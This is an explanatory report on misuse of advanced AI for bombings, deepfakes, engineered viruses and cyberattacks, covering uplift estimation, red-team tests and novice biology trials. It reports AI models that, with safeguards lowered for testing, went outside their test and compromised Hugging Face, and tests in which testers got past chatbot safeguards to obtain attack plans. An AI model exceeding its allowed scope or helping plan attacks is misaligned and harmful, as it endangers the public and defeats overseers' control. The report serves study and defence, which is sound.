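# Misuse of advanced AI for bombs, deepfakes, engineered viruses and attacks on nuclear command, and why these capabilities are hard to remove

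## What misuse means and how its risk is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software, produce pictures and sound, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People can also use these abilities to do harm. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes by using an AI system.

People who warn about misuse usually describe one of four scenarios. A would-be bomber asks a chatbot for help with explosives. A fraudster or a bully makes a *deepfake*, which is sound, an image or video that is made or altered with AI and passes for a record of a real person or event. Someone uses AI to produce or redesign a dangerous virus. An attacker uses AI to break into critical computer systems. In the gravest version of this last scenario, the attacker reaches nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people,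 sensors, networks and procedures used to warn of an attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons.

Criminals already use deepfakes for fraud, while concern about engineered viruses rests mostly on experiments and expert judgement. Comparing the scenarios requires some definitions and a little arithmetic to establish what would count as AI having made a difference.

### Frontier models and how people reach them

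Concern about misuse centres on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. A model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During pre-training, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's knowledge builds up across the weights as a by-product of this training, and nobody writes it in by hand.

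Developers then train the model further. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as medical images. Developers also reward answers they want and penalise answers they don't, and at this stage they can teach the model to decline certain requests.

Most people use a frontier model through a company's service. The model's weights, its learned parameters, stay on the company's computers, so the company can filter requests, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and poorly funded organisations gain a lot from such models. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall one after release. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

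### The borders of misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against what the developer intended. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The fourth category is structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper's definition of misuse excludes a state that trains its own model to attack its enemies, because the developer and the user want the same thing. The plainer definition, deliberate harm by a person using AI, includes that case.

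Misuse is harder to distinguish from accident when a malicious user causes more harm than he intended. Suppose a criminal has a model write a program to lock one company's files, and an error in the code lets the program spread to a hospital. This is still misuse, because he set out to do harm and the error only widened it. The same error in code written for an honest programmer would be an accident.

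A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, illustrates the difference between misuse and loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to evaluate their hacking ability. The testers wanted the models to attack software inside the test, but the models went outside it and compromised Hugging Face. This was not misuse, because no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. If a thief had directed the same models to attack the company, it would have been misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a later model, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to harm, each needing its own protections.

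Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

### Uplift

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means open to them, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Showing it requires comparing how far two groups get, one with the model and one without, as in the laboratory trial of novices described in a later section. A transcript of a model answering an alarming question is not enough alone, because the answer may already be in a library, may be wrong, may be something the person cannot act on, or may help with a part of the task that was not holding them back.

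How risky a model appears depends partly on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. If developers instead compared each model only with the one before, many small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any single increase looking serious.

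But on release day, a company needs to know how much its own model adds to what people can already get, and a comparison with a fixed date doesn't measure that. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to take other public models into account. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a model can show large uplift over 2021 and almost none over its competitors, so readers need to know which comparison a claim about uplift uses.

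### The basic sum

Uplift to one person is only part of the risk to everyone else. The simplest estimate is:

expected attacks = number of people who try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people attempt an attack in a year and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 2. If AI raises each person's chance to 1.4%, the expected number rises by 40%, to 2.8. If AI also doubles the number of people who try, because an attack now looks feasible to more people, the expected number is 5.6. An experiment that measures only how often participants succeed would miss the increase in attempts.

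Severity is the third factor. If each successful attack in the example injures ten people, the original two attacks a year cause 20 injuries. If there are 5.6 attacks a year and each injures fifteen people, the total is 84. Injuries more than quadruple because the three changes multiply, even though none of them is dramatic alone.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version of this sum in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They count attackers and attempts per attacker separately, estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each factor would change with help from a model with a given test score. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimate that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven. They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a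 better chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and find that no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

These estimates are structured guesses. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, and language models standing in for experts estimated it for the others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. I think the most useful result is that the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

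That is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but it also means the factor that doubled the result in the invented example is among the hardest to estimate precisely.

Risk is harder to estimate for rare catastrophes. If, in a hypothetical case, five people a year each attempt an attack with a 0.1% chance of success, one attack should succeed about every 200 years. If that attack would kill a million people, the average is still 5,000 deaths a year, and if the chance of success were actually 0.2%, the average would double to 10,000. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's own estimates of this kind as highly uncertain because historical data is lacking, and useful mainly for deciding which scenarios to look at first.

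### An attack as a chain of steps

An attacker needs intent, knowledge, materials, skill and a way to deliver the attack. Intent determines how many people try. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the other four steps. The 1% above could arise if 20% of those who try get the necessary knowledge, 50% of those get the materials, 20% of those have the skill, and 50% of those deliver the attack. If the first figure rises from 20% to 28%, the chance of success rises from 1% to 1.4%. If everyone who tried had perfect knowledge, it would be 5%, and it could go higher only if another step became more likely to succeed.

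A model helps with some of these steps more than others. It can explain things, so the most obvious uplift is in knowledge. Hands-on skill is harder to teach in words, though a model can help someone work out why a procedure failed, as a teacher would. A chatbot cannot hand over physical materials or transport a device. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back. People usually intend harm before they turn to a chatbot, but easier success may tempt some who would otherwise never have tried.

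Deepfakes and cyberattacks avoid most of the physical obstacles because their materials are software and they are delivered over a network. An AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, may therefore perform steps that once required a skilled person. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without humans, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. But by September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

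### What the International AI Safety Report found

That report is the broadest official survey of the subject. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and it covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, and warn that the groups overlap. Under malicious use they have four headings:

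- AI-generated content and criminal activity. Scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but good figures on how common they are do not exist.
- Influence and manipulation. In experiments AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing; real-world use was not yet widespread.
- Cyberattacks. Criminals and state-associated groups actively use AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more remained uncertain.
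- Biological and chemical risks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility of meaningful help to novices.

Explosives and nuclear command have no heading of their own. A developer that cannot rule out uplift in biology has not shown that uplift exists. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem of making policy under such uncertainty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks ineffective rules and waiting for proof risks serious harm.

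### Capability thresholds

Developers have responded to that dilemma by setting thresholds. They decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test each model for them, and add safeguards when a model has or nearly has them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how these voluntary frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology and chemistry, this means it could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create known threats. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented route to severe harm. Anthropic likewise separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. For known weapons, it promises classifiers (separate programs that check whether requests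 or answers are allowed and can block them), exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Google sets "Critical Capability Levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked" levels for some risks.

These frameworks leave much misuse to other rules. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A bomb that kills dozens falls below that threshold, and so does a deepfake that ruins one person's life. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

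OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a risk threshold can change a company's behaviour but still leave the company to judge its own safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework itself. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

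Murray and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a capability threshold measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself. US aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A capability test doesn't give such a figure because it doesn't measure how many people will attempt misuse or how much harm they would do.

### Three places to intervene

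A developer can limit what a model is able to do, who may use it, and what it is allowed to answer. To limit the model's abilities, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to erase that knowledge from the model after training. Vetting users restricts access, while refusal training and classifiers restrict the answers users can get.

Each of these involves *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both accepted and harmful ends. The search for a flaw in a hospital's software is much the same whether the person looking wants to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work on closing security holes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

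The choice also depends on how people access the model. A company that runs its own service can tighten access or block a new kind of request the day after a problem appears. Once it publishes the weights, it no longer controls who uses the model, and users can train the refusals away, so the risk depends almost entirely on what the model could do when it was released.

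## Bomb-making: when the information is already public

Instructions for making bombs have circulated in print for decades and online since the early days of the web, so a chatbot that explains explosives isn't revealing a secret. The case for worrying about it rests on the claims that some people who want to carry out a bombing don't know how, that a chatbot explains it in a more usable form than the sources they already have, and that the chatbot's safeguards don't reliably prevent this.

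Chatbots increase the number of successful bombings by this route only if all three claims hold. The evidence that safeguards fail is strong, and the evidence that attackers find chatbots useful is decent. But it is much harder to find a bomb that would not have gone off without AI.

### Who lacks know-how

Some bombers do fail because they lack skill. Faisal Shahzad's car bomb in Times Square, New York, did not explode in 2010, even though militants in Pakistan had trained him. On 1 January 2025 an attacker inspired by Islamic State planted two home-made bombs in New Orleans. Neither went off, but he killed 14 people with a truck.

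People who act without a group have less help. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly survey of terrorism, attributes most attacks and plots in Europe to lone actors or small groups. Lone actors sometimes had a "virtual planner", a militant in a conflict zone who coached them over social media. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism in Singapore, told the German broadcaster DW that they have to some extent moved to chatbots for this support, though he would not say that chatbots had replaced humans. An Islamic State outlet has published its own guidance on using AI.

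Many attackers don't need a bomb. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, and then stabbed three classmates in May 2025. Perfect safeguards on questions about explosives would not have stopped him. The New Orleans attacker also killed people even though his bombs failed.

### Plots that involved chatbots

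In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The survey covers recent plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played a part in preparing violence. It excludes the use of AI for propaganda, which is much more common.

According to the introduction, ICCT had identified "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, but the analysis covers twelve violent plots supported by chatbots. The introduction does not explain the difference, so "about a dozen" is the safest figure to repeat. That figure is for plots, including plans that never became attacks.

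Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in the EU in 2025. A dozen plots on two continents in nearly two years is few by comparison. It is also a minimum, since investigators do not always find or publish a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. When police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026, they alleged that he had used AI in possibly planning a school attack, but did not release details. Where the conversations are known, they show that a plotter asked for help but do not establish that he needed it.

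The best-known case occurred on 1 January 2025, when a man shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. According to ASIS International, investigators' records showed that the man had also looked for guidance on evading the police. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal activity. The man was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, so he was hardly a novice, and nobody has established how far he would have got with a search engine.

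A deadlier explosion hit New Delhi, near the Red Fort, in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The deaths make this case more worrying than Las Vegas, but again it is unclear what the chatbot added.

### What former Boko Haram members describe

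The most detailed evidence of attackers finding chatbots useful comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Ingram reports in *The Handler Was the App* that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described using ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot," one told her, as quoted in ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security.

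Juelich found that the groups had specialised units for AI and trained their members to use it. Members asked it for help with planning attacks and with malfunctioning weapons. ICCT adds that they sought to make their explosive devices more powerful, and that jihadi organisations send guidelines on AI to their regional affiliates.

Ingram also describes fighters who used a chatbot for a task unrelated to explosives. They wanted to take a military base and asked how to jump motorcycles over an obstacle, and the chatbot gave them steps suited to their machines and the distance. This saved them from working out the method themselves, but they still had to practice. Mechanics tuned the engines, and the riders dug practice trenches and kept jumping until they stopped falling in. The group went on to capture the base.

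The interviews rely on the memories of people who have left Boko Haram, and there is no comparison group that fought without AI. The group was building bombs long before ChatGPT. The interviews are therefore good evidence that an experienced organisation thinks AI improves its work, but much weaker evidence of what AI could do for a beginner working alone. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich describes the group's use of AI as still "conventional", but warns that some former members recalled earlier interest in mass-casualty weapons.

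None of this has yet changed the overall threat that European security services report. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed. Most of those reports date from 2025, so they would miss a recent change. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make planning, propaganda and recruitment easier without transforming terrorism overnight.

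Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, doubt that a new technology transforms terrorism by itself. They draw on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and on general sale. Chatbots fit that description very well, so her theory predicts their spread among extremists. But adopting a technology doesn't always make an attack deadlier. The New Orleans attacker used smart glasses to scout the French Quarter but killed people with a truck.

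### Were the instructions always available?

The main objection to worrying about AI help with bomb-making is that bombers have managed without it, so a chatbot that only repeats published instructions adds nothing. According to prosecutors, the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine.

People who worry about chatbots reply that finding instructions is only the first step. Public sources contradict each other, some are wrong, and a beginner cannot easily tell which. Unlike a manual or magazine, a chatbot can fit its answers to what one person has and already understands, and he can ask it what went wrong when something doesn't work. Juelich's finding about troubleshooting supports this last point, since members of an armed group that already had manuals and experienced bomb-makers still chose to ask a chatbot.

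Chatbots can also save an attacker time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran an undercover test of four chatbots in spring 2026. GAO says the information they produced was not new, but that they assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. That difference could matter a lot for someone whose anger would otherwise fade, or who would give up halfway through the reading, but it matters less for a patient group. A long search also gives family, friends or the police more time to notice something.

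The disagreement is about how many would-be bombers now fail to get usable instructions. If few do, as the Boston case suggests, better instructions can't help many more people. If many give up or make mistakes at that stage, a chatbot that patiently tutors them could get many of them past it. The known plots don't show which is true, and neither do the chatbot tests described next, which measure whether a model will help, not how much its help adds.

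### How often chatbots help

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The testers posed as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

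The average hides a wide spread. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each of the ten chatbots gave the same number of responses, the other nine together did so only about 5% of the time:

(10 × 12% − 76%) ÷ 9 ≈ 4.9%

So at least one company had got its model to push back most of the time, while most of the others had barely done so. But "actionable assistance" is a broad category. It includes ChatGPT's offer of campus maps to someone asking about school violence, which is disturbing in context but isn't technical know-how.

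Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test in July 2026, putting more than 2,300 requests to 27 models. According to DW, 32% of the requests yielded what the group called "genuinely usable" information. ICCT describes the same result as a third of the models giving helpful answers, which is a different claim, since every model could have helped about a third of the time. DW's version is more specific.

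In October the organisation reported on a wider group. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 60% of more than 130 systems failed when tested with hundreds of prompts imitating people who were organising terrorist activity. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives the same failure rate. This 60% is a share of systems, while the 32% reported three months earlier is a share of requests, so the two figures do not show a rise. A system can refuse most requests and still fall short of a pass mark.

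### The GAO's undercover test

GAO released *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in November at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. The agency examined whether a determined user could get a complete attack plan from the four most used platforms as of April: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid, and labeled the results with letters so that readers could not match them to products.

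ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes a test of four AI platforms. Two produced information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb, with a named target and an exact date and time. The other two produced plans to attack substations in major cities, one with a drone and the other with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the testers got past these safeguards each time with widely known techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

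The grid plans relied on equipment that people can buy, and the chatbot mostly helped with choosing targets and planning. Safeguards that look only for talk of explosives would miss this kind of help.

ABC News also reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform. Four successes in four attempts are striking, but too few to give a reliable success rate. If such attempts worked only half the time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of four successes in a row. GAO warns that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its experts judged that the information was sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, but a professional investigator obtaining it doesn't show that a novice could build a working bomb. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

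Even with those limits, GAO's result fits with the others. GAO's earlier briefing, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, mentions researchers who said they got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. CCDH found that companies' models differ greatly in how they respond to a person who simply asks. In GAO's test, someone who kept trying got past the safeguards of even Claude, the model that did best in CCDH's test. Safeguards are still worth having because they probably stop some impulsive or careless users, but they cannot be the only thing that keeps a persistent person from getting a plan.

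### Missiles and nuclear weapons

Information helps less when a weapon requires more engineering and rarer materials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven areas of abuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. In one case, according to ABC News, users in Yemen tried to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model and failed. Anthropic says that none of the weapons cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so the failure is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

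The main barrier to building a nuclear bomb is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial plants, and governments guard their stocks. In the 1960s, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public sources, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. Even if a chatbot cut that work to a week, a terrorist group would still need the uranium or plutonium.

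Nuclear information might help a government more than a lone bomber, because a state with enrichment plants and engineers has already dealt with the hardest part. That is one reason to restrict the information even if lone bombers could never use it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The classifier is meant to distinguish worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. The partnership makes sense because the agency's experts know from secret work which details matter, and a company's staff generally do not.

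Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests. The kind of error matters, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or just curious. For example, a hypothetical false alarm rate of 1% would flag 10,000 out of a million innocent conversations. Blocking them all would annoy thousands of legitimate users, and reviewing them by hand would require staff who can tell innocent conversations from dangerous ones.

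### Barriers outside the model

Home-made bombs need materials too, though far more ordinary ones. A 2019 EU regulation restricts the public's access to certain explosive precursors, chemicals that can be turned into explosives. It also requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules apply equally whether the buyer learned to make a bomb from a magazine or a chatbot.

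A government that cannot make every chatbot refuse to give bomb-making instructions can still act on the later steps, such as obtaining materials. Suppose 100 people want to make a bomb, 60 of them get usable instructions without AI, and 10% of those 60 obtain the materials unnoticed and build a working device. That makes 6 bombs. If chatbots raise the number of people with instructions to 90, the number of bombs rises to 9. If stricter sales controls then cut the 10% to 5%, the number falls to 4.5, which is lower than before chatbots. The figures in this example are invented, because nobody knows the true percentages.

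The other barrier is the risk of being reported. A would-be bomber who once needed a human adviser risked asking an informant. Asking a chatbot avoids that risk but leaves a record with a company, which can close his account and alert the police. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities, where appropriate, on the cases it disrupted. Courts will now partly decide how much companies owe the public in such cases. ASIS International reports that after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a badly wounded child sued OpenAI over the 18-year-old attacker's use of ChatGPT.

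If a bomber runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no AI company can alert the police, and the first person who could notice may be the shopkeeper who sells him the chemicals.

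## Whether chatbots help untrained people make a virus

Making a virus takes a laboratory, living cells and weeks of work, and one mistake can ruin everything done so far. The worry is that general-purpose chatbots could let people without training in biology do laboratory work that used to require it.

This claim is narrower than the claim that chatbots could cause a pandemic. Obtaining the materials and releasing a virus are separate steps, and the laboratory experiments with novices test only the bench work.

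Making a virus takes knowledge that can be written down, such as which materials a job needs. It also takes *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people mostly learn by doing, such as keeping a sample free of germs or judging by eye whether cells look healthy. A chatbot can supply much of the written knowledge, but people disagree about how far it can make up for missing practical skill.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation found that teams writing plans for a biological attack did not do significantly better with the chatbots of the time than without them. The same year, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild, statistically uncertain advantage on written biology tasks. Neither study tested laboratory work.

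### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so not all were new to the subject.

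Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice without those safeguards.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks did not combine into a usable process. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

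The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was finishing three core tasks. Very few people in either group managed it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
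| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

AI came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It passed that standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without), but the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for this. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

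The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group reached each stage except the final one of the DNA task. The models therefore seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks.

### What the trial rules out

A 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the core tasks, chatbots could have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter of what it would have been to multiplying it by 2.6. A fivefold or tenfold increase doesn't fit the data. In absolute terms, chatbots could plausibly have raised the success rate by up to about seven percentage points or lowered it by up to ten.

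The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

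The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. They decided on this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it probably gives the best single estimate of the effect of mid-2025 models.

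The importance of a factor of 1.4 depends on the harm. In the first section's invented example, the same increase added less than one successful attack a year. But if a successful attack could start an epidemic, a 40% rise in even a tiny probability would be serious.

The result still surprised people who had expected more. A panel of biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted that 12% would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that its forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The models of mid-2025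 produced far less uplift than that.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a furnished laboratory and a stock of materials, which a lone attacker would have to obtain, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they could study only during sessions, had just four hours of training in using chatbots, and stopped after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could continue for a year. METR says it is not yet known whether trials of this kind overstate or understate the real effect.

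A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gives weak evidence that chatbots help untrained people with laboratory work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day task with bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, but a final chemical check confirmed the product for only three and two of them, respectively.

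The pilot was so small that its results prove very little. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, and a lone attacker could not count on that help. The pilot is more useful for showing where people struggled. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

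### Larger gains on a screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, with models for some and without them for others. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

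The study's headline is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%:

5% accuracy = odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053

0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%

So accuracy rose about three and a half times. That is still a large gain, although novices with models got most answers wrong.

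Novices with models also beat human experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts without models scored 22%. This shows that a novice can now get answers to some questions that used to require a virologist. It doesn't show that a chatbot turns a novice into a virologist, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

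The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. The novices either failed to get the best answer from the model or got it and did not trust it.

Against the trend in the other tasks, novices without models scored higher on one long virology problem than those with them, 58% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding the right source. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

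The models in this study had their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of the people using them showed no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards. That figure includes both people who were never refused and people who easily got around a refusal. The safeguards of mid-2025 therefore did little to hinder novices asking sensitive questions.

### Why the bench and the screen disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the on-screen and laboratory results. The three-and-a-half-fold gain seen on screen lies outside both the interval for the core laboratory tasks and the pooled interval. The tasks differ, and the natural explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach through text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual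 work best by watching someone do it.

But that explanation does not fit the results across the tasks. Cell culture was supposed to need a teacher most, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. It was also the task where AI came closest to a clear benefit. The models did not help with DNA assembly, even though much of its difficulty lies in analysing sequences on a computer before the bench work starts.

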